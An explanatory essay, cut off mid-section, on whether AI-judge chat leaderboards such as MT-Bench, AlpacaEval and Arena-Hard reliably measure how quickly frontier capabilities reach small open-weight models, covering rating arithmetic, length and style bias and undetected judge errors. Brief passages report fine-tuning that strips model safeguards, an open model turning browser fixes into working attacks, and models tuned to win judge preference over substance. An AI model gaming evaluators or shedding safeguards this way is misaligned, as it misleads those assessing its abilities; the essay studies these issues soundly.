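# Are judge-based leaderboards a sound signal of how fast AI capabilities reach open-weight models?

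## What is being tracked, and what is a judge-based leaderboard?

Judge-based leaderboards rank AI chat models by having another AI model compare or grade their answers. Small models that anyone can download have often scored close to the best commercial systems, and some observers take this as evidence that the newest AI capabilities reach ordinary computers within weeks or months. Testing that interpretation requires being clear about which models are catching up and what the rankings measure.

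### Open-weight models

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model gives useful responses. Many leading developers keep the weights private and sell access instead, so customers send text to the company's servers and get text back. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, places such models partway along a spectrum. The spectrum runs from models used only inside the company that developed them to releases that include training data and code and set no limits on use.

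Most models that people call "open source" are only open-weight, because their developers don't release the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided the description of training data that the standard open-source definition requires.

A frontier model is one of the most capable publicly released models at a given date. Frontier models can be open or closed, though the very best have usually been closed. In the ranking that Mozilla reproduced for 1 September 2026, the top four models were closed and the next four were open.

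A company that serves a closed model can withdraw it, ban a customer or add a filter overnight. These controls don't work on weights that other people have downloaded. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete their copies, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a real barrier for casual users, but anyone who has saved or re-uploaded the files still has them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open releases "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are public. Several of the framework's contributors work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that itself publishes open-weight models.

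Safeguards are equally hard to keep in place. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model (train it a little further) until it stops refusing harmful requests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have tuned thousands of text models specifically to disable safeguards. If the developer finds a flaw after release, it can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone switch.

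The same loss of control makes open weights useful. A hospital can run the model without sending patient data to a third party, a researcher can study its inner workings, and no provider can change or retire it while people depend on it.

### Why the delay matters

If a closed frontier model becomes good at something dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks, its developer can watch for misuse and cut off offenders. Nobody can do this for an open-weight model with the same skill. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long open-weight models take to catch up because that time can be used to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the gap as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards.

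*Open-weight models*, a page collecting the research institute Epoch AI's work on the subject, gives an example of the kind of capability that may reach these models. Browser makers often publish the source code of a security fix before users receive the update. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI, had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

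Governments have started to test models before their weights are released. In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They did this after Moonshot put the model online on 16 July and before it released the weights, which it planned to do by 27 July. The delay also matters to legislators, because some AI laws attach duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Those laws are less effective if models below that threshold soon have similar abilities.

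### Two different lags

Capability diffusion is the spread of an ability from the first frontier model that has it to models that many people can run. The usual measure is the lag between the first closed model to reach a given score and the first open-weight model to reach it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days from when any publicly available closed model first had an equal or higher score to when the open model's weights became public. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro had a lag of 64 days, because Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score.

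Raschka also gives a figure of 93 days for the same model. That is how old its level of performance was on 3 December, when another 29 days had passed and it still led the open models. Reports of "the gap" do not always specify which figure they use. Both figures start from a public release, but as Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

The word "open" causes more confusion, because it covers both the best open models and the ones people can run at home, which differ greatly in size. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) gives Kimi K3.1 Pro's size as 3 trillion parameters. A small open model is one that runs on a single consumer graphics card, which currently means up to roughly 40 billion parameters.

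That limit comes from memory. To run at a useful speed, the whole model has to fit on the card. Epoch AI did the sum in August 2025 for Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card that then cost under $2,500 and has about 30 gibibytes of usable memory:

memory needed = weights + working memory for the text + overhead

Compressed to about four bits each, the weights take 0.54 bytes per parameter, so 40 billion parameters need about 20 gibibytes. A text of 8,000 tokens (word fragments) takes another 6.6 gibibytes and the software about 2, which just fits. The ceiling of 40 billion is generous, because models that reason at length can write 20,000 tokens for a single answer. Epoch puts the working memory for that at about 15 gibibytes, which by the same arithmetic leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters. Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, is a current example of the class. Its compressed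 version runs on an older gaming card with 24 gigabytes, according to *Qwen3.8-27B requirements* (Popular AI, 2026). The compressed weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro alone would fill about fifty RTX 5090s.

Capability diffusion has to be split into the lag of the best open model of any size and the lag of small open models, because one can be short while the other is long. Suppose a closed model first scores 70 on some test in January. In April, a company publishes the weights of a two-trillion-parameter model that also scores 70. The first open model that scores 70 and is small enough to run on a gaming card appears the following January. The best open model was three months behind, and small open models were twelve months behind. If a small model had already tied with the closed one on a chat leaderboard in April, someone who looked only at that leaderboard would conclude that the ability had reached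 home computers nine months before it did.

Real figures show the same split. Mozilla sorted open models by the hardware they need and found that the best model for a single server scored ten points below the top of a widely used index, while the best for a single graphics processor scored twenty-three below. (The single-processor category may include data-centre processors with far more memory than a gaming card. If so, the drop for home users is larger.) Epoch AI's 2025 estimates also show a longer lag for small models, at 6 to 12 months in August, than for the best open models, at about 3 months in October, though the two estimates used different methods. Epoch AI has since found an average lag of four months for the best open models from January 2026 on.

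Which lag matters depends on whose misuse is the concern. Tse and colleagues argue that mainly well-resourced actors could misuse the largest open models, because serving and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise. That seems right for fine-tuning, but using a large open model unmodified is easier because hosting companies run them for paying customers. AISI estimated that a long simulated network attack would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, two leading open models. Hosting companies can at least keep records and close accounts, but nobody outside has even that control over a small open model running on a gaming card in a private home. Small open models are also the ones whose leaderboard scores have caused the most surprise.

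### Four kinds of evidence

A judge-based leaderboard gives every model the same fixed list of prompts, often a few hundred requests for advice, explanations, code or short pieces of writing. An AI judge, usually a strong language model, then picks the better of two answers to the same prompt or scores a single answer. The operator uses these verdicts to compute a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a model's answer beats a rival's or a fixed baseline's, or an Elo-style rating like those used in chess. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are well-known leaderboards of this kind. The method is cheap, and a new model can have a score within hours of its release.

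On human-voted leaderboards, the judges are people. A visitor to Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena) types a prompt, reads answers from two models whose names the site hides, and votes for one. These rankings can differ from other measures of the same model. Mozilla reports that Kimi K3 entered Arena's ranking for building web pages in first place. On FrontierSWE, a test made of real software-engineering tickets, it scored 81.2, while the closed model Claude Fable 5 scored 86.6.

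Other tests have checkable answers. GPQA-Diamond consists of difficult multiple-choice questions in the natural sciences, and competition mathematics problems usually have numerical answers. Developers can train on public questions, so some evaluators use held-out tests, whose questions they do not publish. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, two of its nine benchmarks were held out: a set of abstract puzzles, and a programming test in which the model rewrites a tool in a different programming language.

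In an agentic test, the model uses real tools to carry out a task with many steps, and the evaluator checks the outcome. For example, AISI's "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines, with a chain of 32 steps from first entry to full compromise. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the chain. The score is the number of steps completed, so the model gets no credit for a well-written account of a failed attack.

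AI models also do some of the marking on tests with checkable answers, which is easy to confuse with judging. For example, the reference answer to a physics question about a stone's speed after falling for two seconds might be 19.6 metres per second. An AI grader reads the response, finds the final figure and reports whether it matches. Evaluators use a model for this because the same answer can be written in dozens of ways. For an open-ended problem, the grader may get a rubric, which lists the points a good answer must contain. In both cases, people decide beforehand what counts as right, and anyone with the reference answer or rubric can check the marks.

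The AI judge of a chat leaderboard compares two answers to, say, a request for advice on a difficult conversation with a landlord, and picks the one it prefers without an answer key. Its preference may track accuracy or it may track length and tone, and readers cannot tell which from the verdict alone. The dispute over judge-based leaderboards is about preferences of this kind. Some set-ups fall between grading against a key and stating a preference, for example when the judge sees a reference answer but still picks a favourite. These are more trustworthy the more the reference influences the verdict.

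### What a sound signal would have to do

To measure how fast capabilities reach open-weight models, a score has to rank models correctly, show how far apart they are, keep the same meaning over time, and resist being optimised.

A leaderboard should at least rank models in the correct order, and someone choosing a free chatbot needs little more. Measuring a lag requires more, because it depends on identifying when an open model has "reached" a closed model's level. Equal scores therefore have to mean equal ability at the task being tracked. Two models can be equally good at writing a polite email but far apart at finding a flaw in a program.

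Distance matters because an error in points becomes an error in months:

error in the lag (in years) = error in the score ÷ points the frontier gains per year

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the frontier was gaining about 80 points a year on Arena. If a small model's rating there were 40 points too high, the model would look six months closer to the frontier than it was. On a scale where the frontier gained only 20 points a year, the same error would make it look two years closer.

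Scores are also easier to interpret when a point has a meaning outside the scale. CAISI uses a method from school testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. On its scale, a model that scores 200 points higher has three times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and Anthropic's closed model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 999, so Claude had about three times DeepSeek's odds.

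The scale behind a score can also change over time. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely quoted average of many tests, was at version 4.1.1 in September 2026 and at version 5.0.1 by 5 November, when Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) appeared. Inkling 2 Small scored 31, enough to make it the top open-weight model from outside China once its developer releases the weights. In Epoch's 2025 data, a 32-billion-parameter model from July of that year scored 51 on the same index. The higher score doesn't show that the older model is better, because the index had since switched to different and harder tests. Raschka avoided this problem by using a separate index built for comparisons across years. On a judge-based leaderboard, replacing the judge or the baseline model has the same effect as replacing the tests.

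Developers can also tune their models for a popular leaderboard, since a high place is good advertising. Epoch AI warns that small open models are especially likely to be tuned to specific benchmarks, so their real lag may be somewhat longer than measured. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models roughly 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. CAISI found a larger difference for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was about 2 months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose and about 8 months behind on CAISI's. Part of that difference could come from DeepSeek choosing tests that favour its model rather than training for them, but either practice would mislead readers of the scores.

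Keeping questions secret works well for a test with an answer key, because a developer cannot train on questions it has never seen. It protects a judge-based leaderboard less well, because the judge is often a model that anyone can query. If a developer trains a model to write answers that the judge scores highly, the model's score will rise even on secret prompts.

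## What does a judge-based score say about the distance between two models?

Converting the gap between two judge-based scores into months of lag requires knowing what a one-point difference means, which depends on how the leaderboard calculates its scores. The three best-known leaderboards, MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, each calculate them differently.

### How the three boards compute a score

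MT-Bench is the oldest and simplest of these benchmarks. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced it with 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. Each question has a follow-up. In one, the model writes a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrites it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, grades each of the two answers from 1 to 10.

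MT-Bench score = sum of the 160 grades ÷ 160

MT-Bench has no baseline model, so the meaning of a grade of 8 depends entirely on how GPT-4 grades. Zheng and colleagues warn that absolute grades are likely to fluctuate more than pairwise verdicts if the judge changes. In their results, GPT-4 scored 8.99, its predecessor GPT-3.5 scored 7.94, and the small open model Vicuna-13B scored 6.39.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes how AlpacaEval 2 compares answers instead of grading them. The tested model answers 805 fixed prompts, for which GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, has already written baseline answers. GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge, and for each prompt it gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better than the baseline.

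win rate = 100 × average of these probabilities over the 805 prompts

The baseline scores 50 against itself by definition. The board's main figure is a length-controlled win rate, an estimate of the win rate if both answers were equally long. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 40.4 on that measure in March 2024.

Arena-Hard was designed to have harder prompts. *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the original version. Its developers took 200,000 prompts that visitors had typed into Chatbot Arena and sorted them into about 4,000 topics. A language model checked each prompt against seven criteria, including specificity, domain knowledge and problem-solving. The developers kept 250 topics with high average scores and drew two prompts from each, for a total of 500.

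The baseline is GPT-4-0314, the version of GPT-4 from March 2023. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, first writes its own answer to the prompt, then gives one of five verdicts, from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". It judges each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped, so every model receives 1,000 verdicts. A heavy defeat lowers a model's score more than a narrow one. The developers then fit a Bradley-Terry model, which assigns each chatbot a strength so that the differences in strength match the verdicts as closely as possible.

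Arena-Hard score = expected win rate against the baseline, given the fitted strengths

Arena-Hard version 2 has 750 prompts. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a 2026 paper on AI judges, describes them as 500 hard prompts, mostly in software engineering and mathematics, and 250 creative-writing requests. OpenAI's o3-mini is probably a baseline, since it scores exactly 50 in Wizwand's list of published results, *Chatbot Evaluation on ArenaHard v2*.

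Of the three, only Arena-Hard version 2 still appears in announcements of new models. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports it for a small open model from Nvidia, and *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) reports it for another model of about the same size, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The audio paper leaves out the style correction so that its score is comparable with other developers' published figures, whereas the paper on AI judges applies it. Published "Arena-Hard v2" scores are therefore of two kinds, which should not be compared with each other. Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives human-voted Arena ratings for its models with 31 and 26 billion parameters.

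AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench are now used mainly in research on training methods. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, uses both together with Arena-Hard. According to *What is AlpacaEval?*, a reference page by the software vendor Klu, the official AlpacaEval leaderboard last changed on 27 December 2024 and contains no frontier models from 2025 or 2026. It therefore can't show how far today's open models are behind the frontier.

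### What a rating difference means

Win rates and Elo-style ratings are two ways of writing the same information. Son, Oh and colleagues (2024), in *Arena-Lite*, give the standard conversion. If one model's rating is d points above another's, the chance that a judge or voter prefers its answer is

P = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

and, going the other way,

d = 400 × log₁₀(P/(1 − P))

A model with the same rating as its opponent is expected to win 50 of 100 comparisons. A lead of 100 points raises that to 64, a lead of 200 to 76, and a lead of 400 to 91. The formula uses only the difference between the two ratings, so ratings of 300 and 200 give the same result as 9,300 and 9,200.

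This causes trouble when people express a lead as a percentage. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* states that the top closed model led the top open-weight model by 3.3% in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024. The ratings come from Arena, where people vote, but the arithmetic would be the same with an AI judge. The comparison uses the best open-weight model of any size, not just those that can run on a gaming card.

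The two models were Claude Opus 4.6, with a rating of 1,503, and Z.AI's GLM-5, with 1,454, so Claude led by 49 points. (Dividing 49 by 1,503 gives the 3.3% in the survey's highlights, and dividing it by 1,454 gives the 3.4% in its main text.) The formula gives P = 0.57 for a 49-point lead, so we would expect voters who saw answers from both models to choose Claude about 57 times in 100.

Adding 1,000 to every rating on the board would give Claude 2,503 and GLM-5 2,454. The difference would still be 49 points and Claude would still be predicted to win 57 times in 100, but its percentage lead would drop to 2.0%. Subtracting 1,000 instead would raise the lead to about 11%. The percentage depends on where the scale's zero is, as it does with temperature, where 20°C is not twice as warm as 10°C. The zero is not fixed in practice either. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), from the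 group that then ran Arena, listed GPT-4 at 1,227, while the AI Index gives OpenAI's top model of early 2023 a rating of 1,322, using later data and a different calculation.

The same conversion works for all three dates in the AI Index:

| Date | Closed lead in points | Lead as the AI Index states it | Lead if every rating were 1,000 higher | Expected wins for the closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
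| May 2023 | 174 | 15.2% | 8.1% | 73 in 100 |
| August 2024 | 7 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 51 in 100 |
| March 2026 | 49 | 3.4% | 2.0% | 57 in 100 |

The AI Index is right that open models almost caught up with closed ones in voters' ratings in 2024 and then fell back, and that finding doesn't depend on where the scale's zero is set. But it doesn't follow that an open model "3.3% behind" has 96.7% of the closed model's ability. A 49-point lead would be about seven months of progress at the rate Epoch AI estimated for the frontier in 2025, 80 points a year.

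### Why the gaps come out too small

Even a correct rating difference measures only how often one model's answer beats the other's. If most prompts are easy, the rating difference will be small however large the difference in ability is.

Suppose that 80 of 100 prompts are requests like "suggest a name for my cat", which both models handle well, so that the judge picks each model half the time. On the other 20 the stronger model wins nine times out of ten. Its overall win rate is

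0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%

which converts to a lead of 56 points. On the hard prompts alone the lead would be 382 points. Someone who sees only the 58% cannot tell this case from one in which the stronger model is slightly better at everything. Anyone who worries about dangerous capabilities cares mostly about the 20 hard prompts.

LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, performed about as well as GPT-4-0314 in voters' comparisons on English prompts in general, but dropped sharply in the ranking when LMSYS counted only the votes on hard prompts. On Arena-Hard, where GPT-4-0314 is the baseline and scores 50, Llama 3 8B scored 20.6, which converts to a deficit of about 234 Elo points. An AI judge produced the Arena-Hard score, so it is not strictly comparable with the votes, but both show the model doing worse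 on hard prompts. A reader who looked only at the general English ranking in spring 2024 could have concluded that GPT-4's abilities had reached a model with 8 billion parameters in little more than a year.

Harder prompts reduce the problem. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), the full paper on Arena-Hard, compared two sets of 250 prompts from a large collection of real conversations, one selected by the paper's method and the other at random. The rank correlation with Arena was 0.915 for the selected prompts and 0.455 for the random ones.

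Hard prompts don't help, however, once models are much stronger than the baseline. A win rate cannot exceed 100, so the same difference in strength changes the score less near the top. Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade 2, with 30 billion parameters, scored 88.2 on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard version 2 in March 2026. A model 100 rating points stronger would win 64 of 100 direct comparisons with it but, by the formula, would score only about 93. The same 100 points would lift a model that is level with the baseline from 50 to 64. A small open model at 88 and a frontier model at 93 therefore look almost level when the difference between them is much larger.

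Son and colleagues explain the loss of information prompt by prompt. A prompt helps to rank two models only if one model's answer beats the baseline's and the other's loses to it. As models improve relative to a fixed baseline, both win on more prompts. They propose having the models compete directly in a knockout tournament on each prompt, which removes the baseline but not the effect of easy prompts.

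MT-Bench has a ceiling too. In June 2023, GPT-4 was 1.05 grades ahead of GPT-3.5 on MT-Bench and 97 points ahead on Arena. GPT-4 was only 1.01 grades below MT-Bench's maximum of 10, so another improvement of similar size would have reached the top of the scale.

The choice of formula can also affect whether an open model appears level with a closed one or clearly behind it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* lists each model's average verdict on a scale from 0 to 1, instead of fitting strengths. Claude 3 Sonnet, a closed model, and Meta's open-weight Llama 3 70B both have 0.491 there. On the official board they had 46.8 and 41.1, with error margins that did not overlap.

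Changing the judge can shift scores even more. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus as the judge on Arena-Hard, the score of Yi-34B-Chat, a small open model, rose from 23.1 to 46.6, while that of GPT-4-0613, a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, fell from 37.9 to 30.6. Yi went from 15 points behind GPT-4-0613 to 16 points ahead. Li and colleagues had a good reason to prefer GPT-4 Turbo, since its ranking agreed much better with Arena's. But the case for trusting its scores then depends on how much agreement with Arena can establish.

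### What agreement with Arena establishes

The developers of these boards validate them against Arena, usually with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Dubois and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between the length-controlled AlpacaEval and Arena across 38 models, up from 0.94 without length control.

Li and colleagues thought this measure too forgiving, and in their April 2024 post introducing Arena-Hard they put two others beside it. *Separability* is the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. *Agreement* looks at the pairs that Arena can tell apart with confidence. A board gets +1 for a pair if it confidently gives the same order, −1 if it confidently gives the opposite order, and 0 if it can't tell, and the result is the average. For 20 leading models of April 2024, they reported:

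| | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with Arena | 0.913 | 0.908 | 0.941 |
| Agreement with Arena | 26.1% | 81.2% | 89.1% |
| Separability | 22.6% | 83.2% | 87.4% |

A leaderboard can have a high correlation and still fail to separate most of its models. MT-Bench looks as good as AlpacaEval in the top row, but it could confidently separate only about 43 of the 190 pairs that 20 models form, while Arena-Hard could separate about 166.

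For measuring a lag there is a further difficulty. In principle, the right order would be enough to find the first closed model at the open model's level. But the open model has to be in the right place, and a correlation across dozens of models says little about any one of them. The formula, for n models without ties, is

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences)/(n³ − n)

A judge-based ranking can have an excellent correlation with the correct order even if it badly misplaces a few models, such as small ones tuned to please a judge. If 38 models are in perfect order and one open model is moved up 13 places, its squared rank difference is 169. The 13 models it passes each move down one place, which adds 13. The sum is 182, and the correlation is still 0.98. An open model could therefore rank above 13 better ones without lowering the correlation below the figure that Dubois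 and colleagues report, though they don't show that any model was so badly misplaced.

The correlation also depends on which models are in the list, because pairs that are easy to rank, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, raise it. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges on 100 English prompts and 20 models that were stronger and closer in ability. For the general-purpose models used as judges, the correlations with Arena ranged from 0.67 to 0.78, but the uncertainty was large. One judge's 0.69 had an interval from 0.29 to 0.92. The paper attributes the lower values to the closeness of the models. With so few prompts, the result is weak evidence that AI judges have got worse, but it is a good reason not to assume that the 2024 figures hold for current models.

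Individual verdicts show the same pattern. Zheng and colleagues found that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human voters about 70% of the time when two models were closely matched and nearly 100% of the time when they were far apart. Judges are therefore least reliable when an open model has almost caught up with a closed one, which is around the point used to measure the lag.

Spearman correlation doesn't measure the distance between models, because it uses only their ranks. Stretching or squeezing the scores doesn't change the correlation as long as the order stays the same. Dubois and colleagues chose it for this reason, since win rates and Elo ratings aren't linearly related. In their full paper, Li and colleagues say that such correlations give only a coarse signal and don't measure how large the differences between models are.

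A small experiment by Dubois and colleagues shows how much this leaves open. They ranked five models on AlpacaEval with three different judges, and all three produced the same order. The gap between Mistral Large and GPT-4-0613 was another matter:

| Judge | Mistral Large | GPT-4-0613 | Gap in win rate | Gap in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.7 | 30.2 | 2.5 | about 20 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 28.2 | 20.5 | 7.7 | about 73 |
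| Mistral Large | 45.5 | 34.3 | 11.2 | about 82 |

If the frontier gained 80 points a year on this scale, the same pair of models would be three months apart with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and eleven months apart with Claude 3 Opus. Mistral Large gave itself the biggest lead, but the range is still eight months without it. Yet the rank correlation between any two of these judges is 1.

A distance in preference also doesn't have to match a distance in anything else. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta that had not been trained to chat, on about 3,000 conversations. Its MT-Bench grade rose from 2.74 to 5.95, about half of the way to GPT-4's 8.99. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, rose from 35.2 to 37.3, or 4% of the way to GPT-4's 86.4. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a little good data quickly teaches a model a style that GPT-4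 prefers, and recommended using both kinds of test together.

### When the order is enough

Few developers of these boards set out to measure lags. Li and colleagues write that developers generally use benchmarks to select models, not to certify their performance. Suppose a team has trained six versions of a chatbot and wants to know which one users will like best. In 2024, the team could get an answer from Arena-Hard for about $25 per model, while collecting thousands of human votes for each version would have been slow and expensive. The six versions also share a base model and much of their training data, so many of the judge's biases affect them about equally, and a distorted scale does little harm to the team's choice.

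That seems right as a defence of the method, though it works better for some boards than others. Versions of one model are often very close in quality, and MT-Bench could not separate most pairs even among 20 different models. On Arena-Hard, the error margins were typically two or three points either way, so a one-point lead is no reason to choose one version over another.

Careful users also keep the set-up fixed. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), a study of training methods, used its own choice of judge and settings to run all its models through the same version of AlpacaEval. It warns against comparing the results with the public leaderboard and notes that the 0.98 correlation holds only for the default judge and baseline. It treats differences of a few points as only suggestive, because each model came from a single training run.

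A small open model and a frontier model come from different companies, with different training data and styles, so there is much less reason to expect the judge's errors to cancel than when two models are similar. The goal is also to measure how far apart they are, rather than to choose one. The documentation for tatsu-lab's *AlpacaEval* says that the leaderboard should not replace human evaluation in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to release a model, and that its prompts may not represent advanced uses.

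## What makes an AI judge rate a small open model too highly?

Researchers have measured four effects that might lead an AI judge to overrate a small open model. The model's answers may be long and well presented, or they may contain mistakes the judge doesn't notice. The model may also have been trained on the judge's outputs, or its developer may have trained it to write the kind of answer judges prefer. Frontier models can benefit from most of these effects too, so they narrow the gap on a leaderboard only when the small model benefits more.

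### Length

AI judges tend to prefer longer answers. Dubois and colleagues measured this effect with GPT-4 Turbo, which is both the baseline and the judge in AlpacaEval 2. They gave it the leaderboard's prompts with an added instruction either to be as concise as possible or to answer in as much detail as possible. Against the model's ordinary answers, the concise answers had a win rate of 22.9% and the detailed ones 64.3%, a difference of about 313 rating points for the same model.

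To calculate the length-controlled win rate, which treats both answers as equally long, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

chance that the judge prefers the tested answer = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with zero giving 50% and higher numbers giving more. The model term is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline. The length term depends on how much longer the tested model's answer is than the baseline's, and it levels off, so another 500 words make little difference to an answer that is already far longer. The instruction term allows for some prompts being harder for the baseline than others. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and averaged the new probabilities over all 805 prompts.

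Suppose a verbose model has a model term of −0.8, a length term of +0.6 and an instruction term of zero. The sum is −0.2, which gives a win rate of 45%. Removing the length term leaves −0.8, which gives 31%. The 14-point difference is the regression's estimate of how much the model gained from length.

With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the three versions. The ranking changed as well. The table compares two closed models with a tuned version of Mistral, a small open model, which writes sixteen answers to each prompt and submits the best:

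| Model | Average length in characters | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned Mistral, best of 16 | 2,616 | 34.9 | 30.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 1,140 | 15.8 | 30.2 |

The tuned Mistral was about 182 rating points ahead of GPT-4-0613 by raw win rate, but level with it after the correction. If the frontier advances 80 points a year, that difference is more than two years of progress.

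The length bias mostly helped open models, though any model can write at length and GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers were long too. Correcting for length generally raised closed models, and the largest falls in rank were among open models that had gone through preference training. Dubois and colleagues think this fits the idea that open models had exploited the bias, since developers of open models were the most likely to optimize for AlpacaEval.

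Extra length can also be useful to the reader, and then the correction for length takes away credit the model deserves. The correction brought the leaderboard closer to Arena's human votes, which is the best evidence that it does more good than harm. That improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07), but together with the experiment on GPT-4 Turbo it makes a good case for the correction.

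### Style

The regression removes only the effect of length. Dubois and colleagues note that it could include other terms, such as one for whether an answer contains lists. But tone and polish are harder to measure than length.

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, studied how much these qualities affect scores on Arena-Hard. They changed the judge's instructions so that it gave a separate verdict on each of five criteria as well as an overall verdict. Most of the tested models were versions of Llama 3 8B. Averaged over four judges, the correlations with the overall verdict were:

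| Criterion | Correlation with the overall verdict |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The figure for style is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same judge gave all the verdicts together and a good overall impression could have raised the mark for style. Models that write well also tend to be right more often, which would explain why correctness has a high correlation too.

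Feuer and colleagues avoid this problem in their other experiment by changing one thing at a time. They altered the answers of their best-scoring 8-billion-parameter model and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again.

| Change to the answers | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Blander and more repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Text compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Irritating, sarcastic tone | 96% |

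The researchers inserted the errors by hand, for example by changing a claim that a condition always held to a claim that it never held.

The sarcasm affected every sentence and the factual error only one, and many people would also reject an answer that was rude to them. So the results don't show that the judge gives tone seven times as much weight as accuracy. But a model could get one important fact wrong in every answer and keep 87% of its score, which is a serious flaw in a measure of capability.

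*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), a paper on preference training, gives an example of the kind of answers a judge has to compare. Asked which language people in Argentina speak, one small model answers in a sentence that it is Spanish, in a variety similar to those of neighbouring countries. Another gives a numbered list on grammar, slang and pronunciation, which the paper presents as the better answer because it is more detailed and better formatted. But the list wrongly connects the Argentine "sh" sound with the letters c and z, when it belongs to ll and y. A reader who doesn't know Argentine Spanish would probably be impressed by the list and miss the mistake.

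Style bias can raise the score of any model tuned for chat, including frontier models. It still narrows the gap between small and frontier models' scores, because small models learn style much more easily than knowledge, as Zheng and colleagues' experiment with LLaMA-7B showed. In Feuer and colleagues' results, one fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters ranked above a version of GPT-4.

Feuer and colleagues also compared rankings of eight leading models. The rankings from LiveBench and HELM, two collections of tests with answer keys, correlated at 0.94 with each other but only at 0.51 and 0.40 with Arena-Hard's. With so few models, a correlation of 0.40 is compatible with anything from a moderate negative relationship to a strong positive one, so this evidence is only suggestive. They tested no other judge-based leaderboard and warn against assuming that all of them have the same biases.

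### Errors that the judge doesn't notice

Even a judge that scored answers purely on correctness could penalise only the mistakes it detected. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tests this ability using difficult questions with known answers in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming.

JudgeBench tests AI judges on 350 pairs of GPT-4o answers, each with one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question. The pairs come from questions that GPT-4o answered several times, sometimes correctly and sometimes not. Since the same model wrote both answers, they have a similar style, and the judge can't simply choose the more polished one. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order swapped, and contradictory verdicts counted as a failure. A judge that guessed at random each time would therefore score about 25%, while one that always chose by some feature of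 the text unrelated to correctness would score about 50%.

These are some of the results with Arena-Hard's instructions to the judge:

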